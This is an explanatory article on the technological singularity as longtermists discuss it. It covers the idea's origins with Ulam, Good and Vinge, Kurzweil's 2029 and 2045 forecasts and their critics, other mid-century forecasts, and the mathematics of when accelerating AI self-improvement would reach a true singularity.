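# The technological singularity in longtermist thought, and how serious analysis of it differs from popular futurism

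## What is the technological singularity, and why do longtermists discuss it?

The technological singularity, often shortened to "the singularity", is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that it breaks with earlier history. Those who expect one often place it around the middle of this century. Most expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, because once machines can do the work of improving machines, the pace of improvement no longer depends on how fast people think and learn. Some heads of AI companies say it has already begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Many critics regard the idea as closer to religion than to science.

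The idea matters in practice because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. If a singularity is near, people alive today may have unusual influence over everything that comes after it. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) rejects the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but describes how it spread through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with money and careers. According to Thorstad, it helped to shift the movement's donations from global health and development aid towards preventing catastrophes from self-improving AI.

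### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's, and mentioned neither a date nor thinking machines. The computer scientist Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, writes that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of a singularity, which is more than Ulam reported.

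The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and, in the passage that Thorstad and many others quote, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good assumed without saying so that improvement would not slow down, but each round of redesign might take longer than the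 last or yield a smaller gain.

Good thought such a machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building it early. He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans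 can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it technology would only produce a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes and suspected that it was not the most frightening one. If he was wrong about the singularity, he expected that no machine would ever "wake up" and that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work it required.

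### Three claims that share a name

Ulam, Good and Vinge made different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each school.

Members of the school of accelerating change hold that new technology helps people develop more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version of this view, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for forecasting a singularity in 2045, in this school.

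The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, leading to a world different in kind from ours. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that world, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

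Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, a chain that starts with 100 improvements dies out after about 900 more. If the average is 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stops it.

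Any of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. If computing, medicine and energy technology improve a little faster in every decade of this century, but nobody ever builds a mind above the human level, change will have accelerated without an explosion or a prediction horizon. If progress is slow and steady for two hundred years and ends in a single superhuman mind that cannot improve itself, people will be unable to foresee what that mind will do, even though there was no acceleration or feedback. An explosion could also follow decades of stagnation, and people might still be able to predict some of its results, just as a weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can safely predict that it will win.

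Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the strong version of the event horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, because progress should depart from the old trend once the designers think at the speed of transistors. Readers who see the word "singularity" in a forecast therefore need to know which claim the forecaster is making, because evidence for one may count against another.

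### A three-part test

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues collected essays by advocates and critics and identified acceleration and discontinuity as the features that the many accounts shared. They treated the two together as necessary and sufficient for a hypothesis to concern a technological singularity. As Thorstad sets out their criterion, an author must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history.

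Writers who seem to agree differ on the first part. Kurzweil tracks how many computations per second a fixed sum of money buys. The futurist Alvin Toffler tracked the total output of goods and services, and the physicist Eric Chaisson tracks the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Good and his successors mean the intelligence of machines, which is much harder to measure than any of these.

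Some well-known positions don't meet the third part. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts acceleration and the arrival of superhuman minds, but thinks this step is no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. In the same July 2026 remarks, Altman kept the word "singularity" but dropped most of the idea of a break, describing "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

The test has gaps. Eden and colleagues allow breaks lasting anywhere from a few hours to years. They also count two very different scenarios as singularities, one in which AI systems surpass us and one in which people enhance themselves until they are no longer recognisably human. Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on this double use, since the word can mean a grave threat in one book and humanity's triumph in another. In 2016 he added superintelligence to the list of common features, explaining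 that the earlier definition had left it out because it was implied.

The test does not require any quantity to become infinite, so a technological singularity is different from a mathematical singularity, which is a time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. Eden and colleagues trace the choice of word mainly to black holes, whose event horizon hides what happens inside from outside observers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of AI with broad, human-like abilities, also uses the word loosely, to mean "a point where our models break".

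### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The second part of the test, accelerating growth, is ambiguous. A quantity that grows exponentially adds more every year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises and the doublings get shorter. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth in which the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The table follows two quantities that both take 24 months to double at first. Each later doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before.

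| Doubling | Size compared with start | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 24 months | 72 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 24 months | 96 months | 3 months | 45 months |
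| 10th | 1,024 times | 24 months | 240 months | about 1.4 days | 47.95 months |

The exponential and hyperbolic quantities look nearly the same for the first two years. But the exponential one takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, while the hyperbolic one takes just under four and becomes infinite at the four-year mark. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a real process must depart from the hyperbolic curve before then.

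Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad uses such figures to show how much a forecaster assumes by choosing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth could still transform the world if its doubling time were short enough, so the term "intelligence explosion" covers any rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that AI systems cause by improving AI, whether or not a model of it reaches infinity. Recursive self-improvement drives this rise. In this process, AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better.

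### Superintelligence, transformative AI and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Many analysts prefer the term "transformative AI" because it is defined only by its effects. They can discuss it without settling what intelligence is, whether machines will improve themselves, or what shape the growth curve will have. Many AI systems of roughly human ability, cheap enough to do most paid work, could transform the economy without any superintelligence, while a superintelligence that its builders never connected to anything might transform very little. Economists can also look for the effects in figures they already collect, such as output and wages, whereas there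 is no agreed measure of how close a singularity is. However, people may recognise a transformation with confidence only when it is well under way, and they can disagree about what counts as "about as much as the industrial revolution".

Longtermists care mainly about the singularity's effects, above all on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Under this definition, a world whose people survived for millions of years under a tyranny they could never remove would also have suffered an existential catastrophe. Good and Vinge both saw extinction as a possible result of superhuman machines, which is one reason longtermists took up the subject. Much of longtermists' concern would remain if AI proved transformative but no singularity followed.

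### Serious and popular futurism

Films and bestsellers have shaped the public picture of the singularity at least as much as research has. Popular futurism describes the future for a general audience, relying mainly on stories, analogies or extended trend lines. Serious futurists state what they forecast, by what mechanism and with what probability, so that others can show them wrong. Eden (2010) asked for much the same when he invited researchers to write about what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims, whether evidence could refute it, and what, if anything, is accelerating. He later complained that critics often attack the malevolent robots of *Terminator*, when the researchers they have in mind worry about machines that are merely indifferent to us.

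Serious analysis and popular futurism are methods, and one author can use both. Vinge was doing serious analysis when he gave a range of dates for the singularity and described what the world would look like if he was wrong. But he relied on a comparison with animals to support his claim that human models of the world would fail afterwards.

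## Why was the singularity expected around the middle of this century?

The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and he repeated it in a 2024 sequel. He projected how much computing power people would be able to buy each year, compared that with an estimate of what all human brains can do, and chose a year in which machines would be far ahead. Other forecasters later arrived at dates near mid-century using different methods, which made his date look better supported than it did on his argument alone.

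### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his version of the idea that each advance in technology helps people make the next. As evidence, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The line on his chart bent upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would have made it straight.

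Kurzweil explained the bend with a small model. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing spending on computers, which produces double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (His printed algebra contains an error, but his equations do lead to this result.) The model has no term for researchers or factories, or for improvements becoming harder to find. Its output also never reaches infinity. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for us to comprehend with our current intelligence.

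On the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. That is a ten-billionfold improvement in 26 years, or a doubling roughly every nine months. Actual growth has been slower. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas the 2001 curve implied about 220,000 times as much. The reported growth is a doubling every sixteen months, and at that rate getting from one brain to ten billion would take 44 years instead of 26. The record therefore supports exponential growth in computing per dollar, but not the continued acceleration that put these milestones before 2050.

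Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. Computing can be measured in calculations per second per dollar, but overall progress has no unit, so nobody can check whether its rate doubled in the last decade. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil takes the law to prove that the singularity is inevitable. Even a long trend in past prices can't prove that.

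### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

To predict a date from the growth in computing power, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 book he scaled up from parts of the brain that researchers had modelled. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that reproducing the image processing in the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that retinal tissue, so scaling up gives roughly 10¹⁴ per second. Estimates based on other regions went up to 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, neuron by neuron, might take 10¹⁹.

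The table sets out the 2005 argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it in similar steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar has grown exponentially | Doublings shortened from three years to about one | Data |
| Growth continues and keeps speeding up | $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s | Extrapolation |
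| Spending on computing rises | From over $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030 | Data, then a projection |
| Computing power of one brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Rough estimate from a few brain regions |
| Computing power of all brains | 10²⁶ calculations per second | The same estimate times ten billion people |
| Software catches up with hardware | Human-level AI by 2029 | Assumption |
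| Machines must be a billion times ahead | Singularity in 2045 | Kurzweil's choice of threshold |

Kurzweil placed the singularity in the mid-2040s by projecting how much computing power a trillion dollars, spent over one year, would buy. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, the computers made in a year would match all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's computers would be a billion times as powerful as humanity. Kurzweil chose the later date because he did not think that merely equalling humanity would change human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

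AI Impacts could find no reason why a billionfold lead should mark the event. Computers that only matched all human brains combined would surely disrupt a good deal, so the calculation works better as a latest plausible date than as a prediction. The threshold is also loose. Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the year 2045 but changes both the quantity and the multiple, describing it as the time when people will have extended their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers.

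Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change the date of the singularity. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it needed a billion times more, 21 years later. These figures assume that growth in computing speeds up. At the recent pace, a thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, would take more than thirteen years, and a billionfold increase would take forty.

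The 2029 date has a separate basis. Kurzweil first gave it in 1999 as the year a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy brain-level hardware by around 2020, and allowed about ten more years for software. He expected engineers to develop the software by scanning the brain and copying how it works. He noted that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, but AI Impacts points out that he never showed how long it would take to turn the scans into working software. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain can grow exponentially while insight into it grows only linearly.

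### Hand-picked events, flattening trends and software

Several of Kurzweil's charts go far beyond computers. The most famous, "Countdown to Singularity", shows the major events of biological and human history arriving at ever shorter intervals. This pattern depends on which events are counted as major, and people remember far more about recent centuries than about remote ones. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accuses Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly criticizes the technology charts for leaving out the many technologies that did not improve exponentially.

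On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly identifies a further problem with the chart of events. Both axes are logarithmic and time runs backwards from the present, so exponential growth always appears to shoot up to infinity "just about now", whenever "now" is. A chart drawn in 1800 would have shown this happening in 1800. These problems seriously weaken the evidence for a universal law, but they do not affect the 2045 calculation, which uses only computing prices, spending and the brain estimate.

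Modis argues more directly in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that trends flatten. He says natural growth processes that look exponential turn out to follow S-curves, which rise quickly at first and then level off. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of the curve, after which growth becomes explosive, but a pure exponential has no knee because where it seems to turn upwards depends only on the scale of the chart. Modis therefore takes the knee to be the point where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, and calculates that the growth still to come is only about ten times what has already been achieved.

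Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one runs out, engineers switch to another. He says computing has already done this four times, moving from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. So far, progress in computing has supported his argument. In 2005 the chip industry had plans for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power, and since then the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of thousands. But past switches do not guarantee that another will happen, let alone on schedule.

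In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tested the two shapes against his own list of milestones. An exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This test has the same weakness as the chart he criticises, because the result depends on which events count as milestones. Someone who counted the smartphone or the revival of neural networks would score it differently.

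Many critics object that computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". The weakest part of his case was how the software would arrive. In Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a 2006 magazine feature, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall predicted that AI would not need to wait for detailed brain scans. He was right, since today's systems learn from huge amounts of data, using networks only loosely modelled on the brain. In the sequel Kurzweil takes this history as support for his focus on hardware, because researchers had the basic idea of many-layered networks in the 1960s but could not make it work well until computing became cheap enough. By his figures, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. This answers part of the objection, because cheap computing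 mattered more than many critics expected, but it did not make it possible to predict how long the missing software would take.

### Would cheap computing transform the economy?

In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) asked how much of the economy would change even if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Kurzweil expects. He noted that people who work with computers feel they live in an age of rapid progress, but that travel, for example, had hardly improved in a generation. He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited.

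His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, their spending stays the same, and the elasticity is about one. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

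With an elasticity below one, computers would mostly keep doing what they do now, very fast and almost free, and their contribution to economic growth would fade towards zero. With an elasticity above one, digital methods would take over one industry after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%. A few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic forecasts useless, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity. Growth could continue at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity stayed very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

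Quiggin thought the true figure was slightly above one, and suggested that it might stay there if many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computation. He mislabelled these problems as "polynomial", and conceded the mistake when a reader pointed out that exponentially growing computing power would make fast progress on polynomial problems. His economic point still holds for problems that do need exponentially more computation. He concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but that even a small chance of very fast growth was worth planning for.

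Kurzweil responds to slow progress outside computing by predicting that physical goods will become a kind of information technology. He argues that once nanotechnology lets people assemble almost any product atom by atom, better computers will lead to better products of every kind. He expected the key breakthroughs around 2025, but they did not happen by then, so Quiggin's question remains open.

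Quiggin (2026) republished the review in October, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, after noticing that it anticipated the current debate about AI and growth. Its subtitle is a joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, whose dates have not changed. Quiggin posted the review again in November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), and applied the same test to the AI boom. He argued that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but thought nobody could be sure.

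### Two other routes to mid-century

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also compared machines with brains. Her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when somebody could afford the computation to train a transformative AI system. Kurzweil had estimated the computation needed to run a system for one second, which is far less than the computation needed to train it.

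Nobody knew how much training would be enough, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was the computation all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four started from the size of the human genome or from the amount of data a very large neural network might need. She weighted the comparisons, then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation and would be easier to train.

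In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and it reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, respondents gave a median of 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were not working from a settled model of how AI would develop.

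The forecasts of 2045, 2047 and 2050 are close together but refer to different events. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, eighteen years before the researchers' median of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task. His 2045 date is for a much later stage, when machines far surpass us and we have merged with them. Cotra's 2050 date was for a transformation of society, which might happen without either of the other two events.

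The methods also don't confirm one another as independent measurements would. Kurzweil and Cotra both relied on falling hardware prices and estimates of the brain's computation, so the same mistake could throw off both forecasts. The survey respondents did not have to explain how they reached their dates, and some had probably heard the earlier forecasts. The reasoning behind each date matters because new evidence affects each one differently. If AI systems began to do most AI research tomorrow, the transformation Cotra forecast would move much closer. Kurzweil's threshold is defined by the computing power that people can buy, so it would move only if AI also made hardware cheaper.

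### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely now expect major changes well before mid-century. In November, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had updated its estimate because of progress in automating AI research. The group now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, though the effects on the rest of the world could take longer to appear.

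The shift had already begun by the end of 2024, when the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for the first general AI system was about 2031. The question required one system that could pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. This is a lower bar than outdoing humans at every task, which explains part of the gap between 2031 and the survey's 2047. The survey's median is also three years old and had just moved by thirteen years in one year, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

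People who forecast human-level AI in detail therefore no longer center their estimates on mid-century. Their dates fall around 2030, close to the one Kurzweil has given since 1999, though mostly for reasons other than his. His 2045 date for the singularity is harder to compare with other forecasts, because neither the researcher survey nor Metaculus asked when a singularity would happen. That date still depends on his own choice of threshold.

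## When does accelerating growth reach a mathematical singularity?

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold of computing power to arrive at 2045. Other models give a date without a threshold because the growing quantity becomes infinite at a specific time. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next and how long each round of improvement takes.

### The growth equation

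Most mathematical models of AI improving AI build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of how capable AI is, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The number k sets the overall pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so the speed stays the same if r is 0, doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by A, or kA^(r−1). Growth is therefore exponential if r is 1, slower than exponential if r is below 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1.

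To find the date at which A becomes infinite, divide both sides by A^r and integrate over time. For r above 1 and a starting value A₀, this gives

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r − 1)kt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. As it does, A passes every finite number. The date is

t = 1 / ((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and r is 2. The formula then gives a singularity after two years. The table compares this case with cases of weaker feedback.

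| r | Kind of growth | A reaches 10 | A reaches 1,000 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 18 years | 1,998 years | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 8.6 years | 122 years | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 4.1 years | 10.0 years | 20 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 1.8 years | 1.998 years | 2 years |

With r = 2, A reaches 10 after 1.8 years and passes every finite number within ten more weeks. It passes 1,000 less than 18 hours before the end. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population has roughly this shape. With r = 1.1, A stays close to the exponential for the first four years, so early data would barely distinguish it from exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised to get a singularity just by setting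 the exponent to 2. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, though it comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. In the example here, the singularity occurs after 200 years when r = 1.01.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains where the exponent in recent economic models comes from. These models build on work by the economist Charles Jones, who described two ways in which research slows down. Researchers get in one another's way, so doubling their number multiplies their output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate represented by a second number, β.

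If A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, r is then 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

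### Growth that speeds up forever but stays finite

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this follows from the decision to raise A to a power, which economists make largely for convenience. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A) and asks how long the whole climb takes. When A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives

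total time = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The model has a mathematical singularity if f(A) stays above zero and the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. For f(A) = 0.5A² and a start at 1, that total is two years. For f(A) = 0.5A, every doubling takes about 1.4 years, so the total is infinite and there is no singularity.

The function A log A lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which increases by the same amount with every doubling, so the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, though very slowly, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If f(A) is A(log A)², the proportions are closer to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 1.64, so A reaches a singularity in a finite time.

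If f(A) is proportional to A log A, growth is doubly exponential. If A starts at 2 and f(A) is 0.5A log A, A reaches 1,000 after 4.6 years and 10¹⁰⁰ after 11.6 years. Exponential growth, with f(A) equal to 0.5A, would take 459 years to get from 2 to 10¹⁰⁰. Moravec had found the same pattern, and noticed that multiplying A log A by the logarithm of the logarithm, then by the logarithm of that, brings the function ever closer to the threshold for a singularity without crossing it. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) likewise separates growth that becomes infinite at a finite time from growth that outpaces any exponential but would take forever to become infinite.

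Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the technological singularity, doubted that a mathematical one would occur. According to Ord, he argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that A log A, which stays finite, was more plausible than a power above 1. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite information processing, from a finite world".

Ord describes one way A log A growth could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as A grows, in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that even a weak tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of this narrow zone.

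Measurements can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because the integral runs over every value of A up to infinity and any data set covers only a finite range. A process could follow r = 2 until A reached 1,000 and then slow to an exponential, and nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the earlier data. Rising growth rates don't imply a singularity either. If a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the capability would still be finite after any number of months.

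### When improvement comes in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose each round adds A² to A, the stepwise version of r = 2. Starting from 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, just over three million, and then more than ten trillion. Every value is finite, because each is the sum of two finite numbers. If each round takes a year, A is 2 after the first year, whereas the smooth equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same value, reaches infinity at that point.

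Whether A reaches a singularity depends on how often the gains compound. If A starts at 1 and ten rounds a year each add a tenth of A², A reaches about 6 after a year. Dividing the year into more rounds gives a higher figure, but any finite number of rounds gives a finite one. The same holds for every function f(A), however fast it grows, as long as each generation takes at least some minimum time.

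Ord warns against using doubling times to detect a singularity. In the yearly sequence above, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first round, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. Someone who tracked only these figures would see almost the same halving pattern as in hyperbolic growth and might predict that growth would reach infinity within months. It would never do so, because each round still takes a year.

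If rounds can get shorter, infinity becomes possible again, and Ord proves exactly when. His theorem has two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, satisfy it because they add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year do not.
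- A must pass every finite level if the rounds go on for long enough. He calls this boundlessness. Adding 1 each round satisfies it, and so does adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. Adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on does not, because the total gain never exceeds 1.

A model in which A grows in rounds has a mathematical singularity if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite at that date, however large the gain per round. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, A passes every finite level before a fixed date.

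Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process reaches infinity, and it takes a century to do so. But if both start at 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, when the second is at about 3. After fifty years, the second is still only at about 70. The theorem classifies what happens in the limit, but people living through these processes would have far more to fear from the first, even though it stays finite.

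### Machines that shorten their own rounds

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, gave an early example in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems take over the work of doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year. This is the same series that reached infinity after four years in the earlier table of doublings.

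Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model. He assumed that the cost of computing initially halved every four years, and that the rate of halving was proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial. Once AI matched the human community, the cost would halve every two years, and the same budget could add more AI researchers. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much AI capacity as the entire human community, the model reached infinity after 4.6 years. It took 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.5 years with a hundredth.

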